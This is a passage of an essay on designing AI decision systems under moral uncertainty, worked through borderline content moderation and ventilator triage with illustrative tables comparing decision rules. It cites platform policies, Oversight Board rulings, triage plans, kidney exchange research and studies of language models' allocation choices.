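The couple with the embryos could ignore the assistant's advice, but a moderation system on a social media platform acts directly on what other people have written, and someone is worse off whichever way it acts. The hard cases are borderline posts, which some readers find hateful and others find merely offensive or legitimate.

### How platforms treat borderline posts

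The *California Terms of Service Report* from X, formerly Twitter, divides posts into those the company leaves up, those it restricts and those it removes. X calls its approach to restricting posts "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach". X's *Our range of enforcement options* explains that the company can keep a restricted post out of search results, recommendations and timelines, so that people find it only on the author's profile. X requires removal when it considers the violation severe enough.

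Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its rules on January 7, 2025. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts, describes the changes in its ruling *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). Meta dropped its ban on claims that a protected characteristic, such as a gender identity, does not or should not exist. It now allows calls to exclude people from bathrooms and sports on the basis of sex or gender, and allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

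Meta also limited its automated flagging to the most severe violations and left users to report the rest. The free-speech organisation FIRE called the looser rules promising. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta had changed both its rules and how it looked for violations, so the drop does not show that there was less hateful content on Facebook.

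AI systems now make many content moderation decisions. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that they were doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the share would pass 90 per cent for some content formats by the end of the year. Meta (2026) promised to keep people in charge of the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, but a decision about a borderline insult is unlikely to be among them.

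Meta's own staff told the Guardian that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly take down posts (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that its latest systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 per cent more violations. Both accounts could be true, since a system can do better than people on average and worse on difficult posts. The Oversight Board's co-chairs warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). ECNL (2025), a civil society organisation, points out that a bias in one language model also reaches every platform that relies on that model, unless the platform corrects it.

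### Split rulings

The Oversight Board's members apply the same rules and human rights law, yet they often disagree. A 2025 ruling concerned two videos, one of a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom and one of a transgender girl winning a race. Both captions denied the transgender person's gender. The majority left the videos up because it found too weak a link between restricting them and preventing harm. A minority thought the videos created an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence, and that human rights law therefore required Meta to remove them. The dispute is partly factual, about what the videos were likely to cause, and partly about how much risk justifies suppressing speech.

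In September 2026, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to welcome refugees even if they committed rape. The majority read the video as accusing refugees in general of sexual crimes. A minority thought it targeted the councillor's supposed opinions and wanted more protection for political speech. The members also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hateful. Most favoured a "High Risk" label, some a milder label and others removal, so a wider choice of responses did not produce agreement.

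### Annotators who disagree

Moderation models learn from posts that people have labelled, and the labellers disagree too. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the posts in the training set.

Most of this disagreement does not seem to come from carelessness. The annotators also highlighted the words that led them to each label, and Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58 per cent of these pairs, more than half of the words the two highlighted were the same, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators apparently read the post the same way but set different thresholds for hate speech, though with only three annotators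 per post, some of the disagreement could still be noise.

Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise that annotators disagreed only over "hate speech" versus "offensive" on 42.6 per cent of the disputed test posts. The other 57.4 per cent may matter more to a platform, because at least one annotator labelled each of those posts "normal".

A standard model trained on the majority's labels matched them on about 80 per cent of the posts that annotators agreed on and 58 per cent of the disputed ones. Some drop is unavoidable, since the "right" answer to a disputed post is often only a two-to-one vote. A bigger problem is that the model was on average 71 per cent confident when it was wrong about a post on the line between hate speech and offensive language. A version with a separate output for each annotator was about 50 per cent confident in such cases, but it matched the majority on fewer of the disputed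 posts.

Most training data does not preserve these disputes. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that settle disagreements by simple majority and nine that discard disputed posts, so a model trained on one of those nine gets no examples of the hardest cases. More than half of the datasets do not report who the annotators were, even though annotators' backgrounds can affect the labels. White and non-white annotators rate racist language differently, according to research cited in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026). Recruiting annotators from the targeted group would help but would not produce a single answer. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that members of the same community have different attitudes to slurs the group has reclaimed for its own use, and that automated moderation fails to capture these differences.

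A designer should not turn these percentages directly into credences, because judging a post hateful is different from judging what the platform should do about it. Someone can find a post hateful and still want it left up. Even on the compromise reading, the designer would have to ask people about the policies or the moral views behind them.

### One thousand flagged posts

Suppose a classifier has flagged 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful and 900 benign, but the platform cannot tell which are which. It can leave them all up, limit their reach or remove them all. The speech-first view gives most weight to the harm of silencing people who did nothing harmful, and the harm-first view to the harm hateful posts do to their targets. The loss figures are invented and assume a common scale.

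| Option | Speech-first cost per benign / harmful post | Harm-first cost per benign / harmful post | Speech-first total | Harm-first total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 0 / 1 | 0 / 20 | −100 | −2,000 |
| Limit reach | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 5 | −300 | −590 |
| Remove | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | −900 | −450 |

For example, limiting reach loses 100 × 5 + 900 × 0.1 = 590 points on the harm-first view. As in the embryo example, the designer's credence in the stricter view lies between 0.1 and 0.5, with a best guess of 0.3. The smooth rule gives equal weight to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Lower numbers are better in the two regret rows.

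| Rule | Leave up | Limit reach | Remove | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC at 0.3 | −670 | −387 | −765 | Limit reach |
| Worst-view maximin | −2,000 | −590 | −900 | Limit reach |
| Maxmin over the credence range | −1,050 | −445 | −855 | Limit reach |
| Minimax regret across views | 1,550 | 200 | 800 | Limit reach |
| Minimax regret across the credence range | 605 | 39 | 565 | Limit reach |
| Smooth rule with *a* at 0.0022 | −770 | −389 | −771 | Limit reach |

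Every rule chooses Limit reach, and the smooth rule does so at any value of *a*. Neither view ranks this option first, but it is only 200 points behind the best option on the speech-first view and 140 behind on the harm-first view.

### Without the middle option

If the platform has no way to limit reach, the rules disagree.

| Rule | Leave up | Remove | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC at 0.3 | −670 | −765 | Leave up |
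| Worst-view maximin | −2,000 | −900 | Remove |
| Maxmin over the credence range | −1,050 | −855 | Remove |
| Minimax regret across views | 1,550 | 800 | Remove |
| Minimax regret across the credence range | 375 | 565 | Leave up |

The smooth rule chooses Leave up when *a* is below about 0.0022 and Remove when it is above. At the threshold, a designer would accept a sure loss of about 730 points to avoid an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. This threshold is much smaller than the 0.35 in the embryo example, mainly because these scores add up the losses from 1,000 posts.

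MEC's answer is also sensitive to small changes. It switches to Remove if the credence in the harm-first view rises from 0.3 to just above 0.34, or if a harm-first point is worth just over 1.2 speech-first points. When Limit reach is an option, MEC selects it at any credence in the harm-first view from about 0.12 to 0.81, and at any exchange rate from about a third to 10 speech-first points per harm-first point.

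By MEC's measure, losing the middle option lowers the expected score by 283 points at the best guess, whereas choosing Remove over Leave up, as a maxmin designer would, lowers it by only 95. The designer of a moderation system may therefore do more good by building a better option than by finding the right decision rule. Randomising between the two remaining options is a poor substitute for a better option. Under maxmin over the range, the best such lottery removes about 81 per cent of the posts, and its lowest expected score is about −747, compared with −445 for Limit reach.

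### Whether limiting reach is a real compromise

Limit reach does well in this example because its invented costs are low on both views. One reason to doubt those costs is that authors may not know their posts have been restricted. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* uses the term "shadow banning" for sanctions that the people affected cannot detect. An author whose post disappears can appeal, but one whose post reaches fewer people may think that nobody liked it. Secrecy also gives a company a reason to overuse the option, because few people will complain. X says that it has labelled restricted posts since April 2023 and lets authors appeal against the label. Without such a notice, a speech-first cost of 0.3 looks too low.

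Some people consider limiting a post's reach wrong in itself. A 2021 Texas law, in the state's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, defines "censor" to include blocking a post, removing it, de-boosting it, or denying it equal visibility. Someone who agrees with that definition might count each limited post as a full point instead of 0.3.

The designer can calculate how strong this objection must be to change the policy. MEC and minimax regret over the range switch from Limit reach to Leave up when the speech-first penalty for limiting a post passes about 0.7. Maxmin over the range switches to Remove at about 0.88. At a penalty of 1, Limit reach scores −1,000 on the speech-first view, the worst score of any option, and the rules disagree exactly as they would if Limit reach were not available.

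People who hold the harm-first view may also reject the compromise. Giving a harmful post with limited reach a penalty of 5 points instead of 20 assumes that limiting reach prevents three quarters of the harm. That may be reasonable for a post that spreads hatred to strangers, but less so for one aimed at a particular person, whose acquaintances may visit the author's profile anyway. The penalty could rise to about 13 before maxmin over the range switched to Remove, and to about 14 before MEC switched to Leave up. Worst-view maximin would switch to Remove at only 8.1.

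### Errors about harm

The example treats the number of harmful posts, 100, as known, but a classifier can only estimate it. If the only options are Leave up and Remove, the credence in the harm-first view above which MEC favors Remove depends on that estimate.

| Harmful posts among the 1,000 | Credence above which MEC chooses Remove |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 150 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.14 |

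At a credence of 0.3, MEC switches to Remove at 113 harmful posts, so a designer who is unsure whether 50 or 150 of the posts are harmful has as much reason to study the classifier as to argue about moral philosophy. If Limit reach is available, MEC and both rules that use the credence range choose it for any number of harmful posts from 46 to 220.

Much of the conflict between the two views comes from this factual uncertainty. Both favour removing a post known to be harmful and leaving up one known to be benign, but they differ over how sure the platform must be of harm before removing a post. If the only options are to leave a post up or remove it, the speech-first view favours removal when the chance of harm is above 50 per cent, and the harm-first view when it is above about 2.4 per cent.

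A better classifier could therefore help more than a middle option. Suppose it could sort the posts into a group of 200 that includes 80 of the harmful ones and a group of 800 that includes the other 20. Removing the first group and leaving up the second would score −140 on the speech-first view and −460 on the harm-first view. Both scores are better than those for limiting all 1,000 posts. But this works only if the classifier's estimates are reliable, and the HateXplain model was overconfident about the disputed posts.

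Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the share of correct enforcement decisions at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of the year. These figures are averages over all enforcement, so they are weak evidence of how many of the 1,000 more doubtful posts in the example are harmful. If the share were that high, both views would favour removing all of them.

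Whether a moderation decision counts as "correct" also depends on the policy. Meta estimates the figure by reviewing a sample of the content it acted on and checking whether each item broke its rules. Removing a post alleging that gay people are mentally ill could count as correct in December 2024 and as a mistake a month later, although the post and its effects had not changed.

The classifier's estimate can hide moral disagreement in the same way. If most of its annotators held a harm-first view, they probably labelled more posts as harmful. A designer who also gives credence to the harm-first view then counts it twice. It would be better to use a separate count for each view. Suppose 60 posts are harmful on the speech-first view and 140 on the harm-first view. The average is still 100, but in the two-option choice Remove now scores better under MEC, at −787 to −882. Limit reach, at about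 −446, would still beat both.

### What the law leaves open

The law can settle part of the question before any decision rule applies. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* describes the European safe harbour, under which a host keeps its protection from liability for illegal content if it acts quickly to remove the content or disable access to it. A host therefore takes a legal risk if it leaves up a post it knows to be illegal. Limiting the post's reach is probably not enough, because people can still find it.

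All three options may remain for a lawful post that breaks a platform's own rules, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires the platform to give a clear and specific statement of reasons if it demotes or removes the post (Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). This makes limiting reach less secretive, which strengthens the case for treating it as a compromise.

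Texas law, by contrast, forbids social media platforms to censor people on the basis of viewpoint (Public.Law, *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 143A.002*). The law defines censorship so broadly that a platform which had flagged the 1,000 posts for their viewpoint could only leave them up. It is doubtful that Texas can enforce the law. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent a challenge to it back to the lower courts, but said that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial choices. *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, by CCIA, one of the trade groups suing Texas, lists further filings up to August 2025.

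A designer should drop unlawful options before calculating regret, because regret depends on which options are on the list. If the law ruled out only Leave up, every rule would still choose Limit reach. But lawful options differ between countries, so a platform may need several policies for the same kind of post. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company restricted more than 27 million pieces of content under local laws in the second half of 2025, many through automated blocks in Indonesia.

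## Medical triage: a worked case

A hospital with too few ventilators cannot reverse its choice of who gets one, because patients who go without will probably die, whereas a platform that wrongly limits a post can restore it the next day. People disagree about whether the hospital should save as many patients as it can or give everyone who needs a ventilator some chance of getting one.

### What published guidance says

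American states and hospital groups have written crisis standards of care, which are plans for such shortages. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Simulating crisis triage* (2026) that nearly all of these plans use the SOFA score, which rates failure across six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. Higher scores mean a worse outlook.

The plans differ in what else they consider. New York's 2015 guideline considers only the likelihood of survival and rules out advanced age as a criterion, according to *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*. A Maryland plan lowers the priority of patients who will probably die of other illnesses within a year. Colorado's 2020 plan considers age, and a Canadian protocol puts frail people aged 80 or over in the lowest priority group.

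These differences change which patients get ventilators. In *Winning the Lottery*, Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues (2025) applied six American plans to nine invented patients and three ventilators. Five plans gave a definite answer, and they produced four different lists of recipients. New York's plan gave a ventilator to a 57-year-old man with late-stage multiple sclerosis, while a Florida hospital group's plan excluded him because of his illness. California's plan gave one to the patient with the worst SOFA score because she was a nurse.

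Disability law limits some of these criteria. Disability Scoop's *Feds Bar Disability Discrimination In Health Care* (2024) reported that a 2024 US rule bars ideas about the value of a disabled person's life from crisis standards of care. According to the Administration for Community Living, a federal agency, the rule also forbids denying treatment using any tool that counts extra life as worth less because of disability. In May 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the rule's deadlines for accessible websites and apps. That delay does not affect triage, but Disability Scoop's *Feds To Reconsider Rule Barring Disability Discrimination In Healthcare* (2026) reported that further changes were likely.

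Lotteries usually have a smaller role. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) reports that an influential 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended maximising benefits first and drawing lots only among patients with similar prospects. The 2020 article also recommended lots over first come, first served, which favours people who can reach a hospital quickly.

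### How many lives the plans save

In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) simulated several triage plans using the records of 3,707 ventilator admissions in Rochester, New York. They assumed that there was one ventilator for every two patients and that anyone who did not get one died.

| Plan | Extra lives per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery | Extra years of life per 1,000 patients |
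|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 |
| Colorado | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| SOFA score alone | 16.6 | 842 |
| New York | 13.1 | 409 |
| Maryland | 8.5 | 423 |

In this case, the plans that saved the most lives also saved the most years of life, although ethicists often treat these as rival aims. A designer may therefore not need to decide which aim matters more. Ranking patients by age is disputed for other reasons, and Herington and colleagues call its legal status uncertain.

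New York's plan gains little over a lottery because it sorts patients into only three tiers, and 86 per cent of these patients fell into the top one. Herington and colleagues modelled a lottery within each tier, which makes the plan mostly a lottery already. (Sohmer and colleagues describe its tie-breaker as first come, first served.)

The plans also affected racial groups differently. Ranking by age saved about 102 extra lives per 1,000 Black patients and 144 per 1,000 Hispanic patients, but only 4 per 1,000 White patients. New York's plan had much more equal results, saving 11 to 16 extra lives per 1,000 patients in each group. Herington and colleagues see choosing New York's plan for its equality as "levelling down", since Black and Hispanic patients would lose far more than White patients would gain. These figures come from one hospital system and may not hold elsewhere.

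### From survey answers to kidney weights

Algorithms already help allocate organs. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Robinson's example of using survey answers to set priorities in these exchanges comes from *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020).

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people online which characteristics ought to affect a patient's priority. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between pairs of invented patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. From these choices the researchers estimated a score *p* for each type of patient, using the formula

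probability of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient in remission from cancer scored 0.24. The formula implies that people would choose the first patient over the second about 81 per cent of the time. Freedman and colleagues point out that the scores do not imply that saving the first patient is four times as important.

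Their algorithm avoids this difficulty by using the weights only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of transplants possible, then picks the matching with the highest total weight among those that reach this number. In simulations, patients of the highest-scoring type got a kidney nearly twice as often as those of the lowest, mainly because of changes among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with almost equal ones that kept the same ranking made little difference. The method works because it never trades a life for another value, so it cannot help a hospital decide whether to save fewer lives in order to give patients equal chances.

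Freedman and colleagues advised against using their weights in a real exchange without consulting doctors, patients and other stakeholders. Later work has looked more closely at disagreement. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) examined the differences between people's preferences. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues trained small language models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. One model's accuracy at predicting those people's other choices rose from 58 to 77 per cent. But when people could also choose to flip a coin, the trained models missed more than three quarters of the cases in which someone did.

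### Language models and scarce treatment

Language models now help clinicians with notes, diagnosis and treatment recommendations (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, 2026). Researchers are also studying their use in emergency triage (for example, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, 2026). This triage sorts patients by urgency, so a model could do it well and still be a poor judge of who should get the last ventilator.

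Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models on that kind of choice. Two patients needed the same kidney, and one had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. About 68 per cent of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models that reasoned before answering chose that patient 9 per cent of the time, and the rest did so 25 per cent of the time. Most of the models almost always chose at random. They held the patient as responsible for the behaviour as people did, but judged it unfair to act on that. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found a similar tendency in 11 models, which put justice ahead of other principles of medical ethics and mostly interpreted it as equal distribution.

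Yet the older models that Dickerson and colleagues tested hardly ever flipped a coin. Two of them always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking. Hosseini and colleagues found that renaming the random option "flip a coin" did not change their own results. They attribute the difference between the two studies to the cases, since their own two patients differed only in past behaviour, while Dickerson and colleagues' patients differed in several ways.

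A hospital therefore can't infer from these studies how a model would allocate ventilators. Hosseini and colleagues' experiment is about blame and deliberately kept the medical effects of the behaviour equal. A model that randomises between equally promising patients might still favour the patient more likely to survive when their chances differ.

### Ten ventilators and twenty patients

Suppose a hospital has 10 ventilators for 20 patients, none of whom will survive without one. With a ventilator, ten patients have a 0.8 chance of survival and the ten worse-off patients have a 0.4 chance. The hospital's allocation system could follow one of three policies. "Survival-first" gives the ventilators to the ten patients more likely to survive. "Lottery" gives all 20 patients the same chance of getting a ventilator. "Mixed" reserves six ventilators for patients more likely to survive and allocates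 the other four by lottery among the remaining 14 patients.

Under the benefit view, a policy's score depends on how many people it saves, and under the equal-chance view, on the worse-off patients' chance of treatment. The last two columns show each view's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Expected survivors | Worse-off patients' chance of treatment | Benefit view | Equal-chance view |
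|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival-first | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 6.86 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Lottery | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The designer's credence in the equal-chance view lies between 0.2 and 0.6, with a best guess of 0.4. All these numbers are invented. A survey like that of Thomas and colleagues, who asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about sharing 500 vaccines among 1,000 nurses, would be poor evidence for the best guess. Average agreement was 37 out of 100 for a lottery and 61 for a committee of expert physicians. Respondents rated policies rather than moral views, and giving a vaccine to a nurse differs from giving a ventilator to a dying patient.

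In the two regret rows, lower numbers are better.

| Rule | Survival-first | Mixed | Lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC at 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.40 | Survival-first |
| Worst-view maximin | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | Mixed |
| Maxmin over the credence range | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.20 | Mixed |
| Minimax regret across views | 1 | 0.57 | 1 | Mixed |
| Minimax regret across the credence range | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.60 | Survival-first |

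With equal weights on credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the smooth rule chooses Survival-first unless *a* is above about 12. A designer that cautious would accept a sure score of less than 0.06 in place of an even chance of 0 or 1, which is hard to defend.

MEC never ranks Mixed alone in first place. Each place moved from a likelier survivor to a worse-off patient reduces expected lives saved by 0.4 and raises the worse-off patients' chance by 0.1, so Mixed is equivalent to a weighted draw between the other two policies.

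Reserving exactly six places is arbitrary. If the hospital can reserve any number, maxmin over the range and minimax regret across views both select seven, while minimax regret across the range selects nine. Compared with Survival-first, reserving seven places saves about 0.92 fewer lives in expectation, and reserving nine saves about 0.36 fewer. MEC still favours Survival-first.

### Trading lives against chances

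Scaling both views from 0 to 1 sets an exchange rate between them that nobody has argued for. Raising the worse-off patients' chance from 0 to 0.5 counts for as much on the equal-chance view as two lives do on the benefit view. The next table shows which of the three original policies each rule chooses when that increase is worth a different number of lives.

| Rule | Survival-first | Mixed | Lottery |
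|---|---|---|---|
| MEC at 0.4 | below 3 | never alone | above 3 |
| Maxmin over the credence range | below 1.33 | 1.33 to 8 | above 8 |
| Minimax regret across views | below 1.14 | 1.14 to 4.67 | above 4.67 |
| Minimax regret across the credence range | below 2.4 | 2.4 to 4.25 | above 4.25 |

If equal chances are worth one life, every rule in the table chooses Survival-first. If they are worth four lives, MEC chooses Lottery and the other three choose Mixed. At the original rate, adding just 0.15 to all the equal-chance scores makes maxmin over the range switch to Survival-first.

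Baker's objection that normalisation hides differences in importance applies here too. Suppose the worse-off patients' chance of survival with a ventilator is 0.6 instead of 0.4. Survival-first then saves only one more person than Lottery, but the rescaled scores are the same as before, so no rule's choice changes. If the designer instead keeps the value of equal chances at two lives, MEC switches to Lottery. A hospital should therefore decide how many lives equal chances are worth before rescaling the scores.

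### Who could justify the cost, and to whom

Mixed saves about 1.14 fewer expected lives per 20 patients than Survival-first. It saves about 2.29 fewer among the patients likelier to survive and 1.14 more among the worse-off patients.

Someone who believes in equal chances can tell the family of a patient who was more likely to survive but lost the draw that the other patient needed the ventilator just as much and deserved a chance at it. A designer who chose Mixed because of maxmin cannot honestly say the same, because their best guess is that the equal-chance view is wrong. They would have to tell the family that the hospital expected to save fewer people because it was unsure about ethics, which seems a poor reason for a death.

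Survival-first also needs a defence, since it leaves ten people with no chance. The hospital can tell them that each ventilator will save twice as many lives elsewhere, which doesn't imply that their lives are worth less. It can add that a person who did not know which group they would be in would have a 0.4 chance of survival under Survival-first, 0.34 under Mixed and 0.3 under Lottery. But this second argument is weak for people with serious chronic illnesses, who may already know they would be in the worse-off group.

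A mixed rule would probably lose fewer lives in practice than in the example, because hospitals cannot predict survival so well. Survival-first saves 100 more lives per 1,000 patients than Lottery in the example, whereas the best plan in Herington and colleagues' simulation saved 29 more. A mixed rule that gave up the same four sevenths of the advantage would lose between 5 and 17 lives per 1,000 patients, depending on the plan, instead of 57. A hospital could more easily defend that loss, but it would still need a better reason than its own uncertainty, such as clear public support for giving everyone a chance.

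### Democratic authority

Many people would object that neither a hospital nor an AI company has the right to set this exchange rate, and that a legislature should decide. Germany's experience shows that this can be difficult to arrange. In 2021 its Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the legislature had to protect disabled people when intensive care was scarce. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains that the resulting 2022 law let doctors consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival. Doctors could not count disability, age or frailty against a patient, or take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

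In 2025 the court declared the law void, finding that it restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage. The court did not rule on whether the criteria were acceptable, and the duty to protect disabled people remains. The national disability council, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, warned in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that patients' treatment might now depend on where they live. The Berlin Senate (2025) promised to work with the other states on a common rule.

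The UK may decide before the next emergency how to allocate intensive care when it is full. *Module 3 Report* (Hallett, 2026) examined how the pandemic affected the country's health services. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* sets out the recommendations, which include a UK-wide framework for these decisions. Governments would have to consult the public, define what triggers the framework and test it in pandemic exercises.

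A decision rule can inform that kind of process without replacing it. Legislators could see that Mixed saves 1.14 fewer lives in the example and decide whether equal chances are worth that loss. Their decision might not satisfy everyone, since earlier research that Thomas and colleagues describe found large groups of people wanting extensive triage and others wanting none. But it would have the democratic legitimacy that van de Poel says a calculation from one decision-maker's credences lacks.

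### Clinicians who disagree with the system

Some doctors reject fixed rules altogether. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the regional medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomed the German ruling and argued that no law can ever regulate triage, because each case needs individual medical and ethical judgement.

There are good reasons to let clinicians override an allocation system, because a score can be out of date or miss something important about a patient. In Sohmer and colleagues' exercise, only two of the six plans gave a ventilator to a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, but the researchers doubted that any physician would refuse her one.

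With unlimited overrides, however, the hospital would no longer be following the policy it still announced. Suppose clinicians overrode half of the draws that worse-off patients win under Mixed and treated patients more likely to survive instead. Expected survivors would rise to 7.43, but the worse-off patients' chance of treatment would fall from 0.29 to 0.14.

Clinicians should therefore be free to correct the system's facts, for example when a patient's condition has suddenly changed, but not to replace the agreed moral policy with their own. It will sometimes be hard to tell which of these an override does, as with the pregnant patient. The void German law generally required two doctors with intensive-care experience to examine the patients independently and agree on the allocation, and a hospital could require the same for overrides. The system should also show whether a patient got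 a place by survival chance or by lot, so that a doctor who sees a patient with a lower chance of survival at the top of the list does not mistake a random draw for a medical error.
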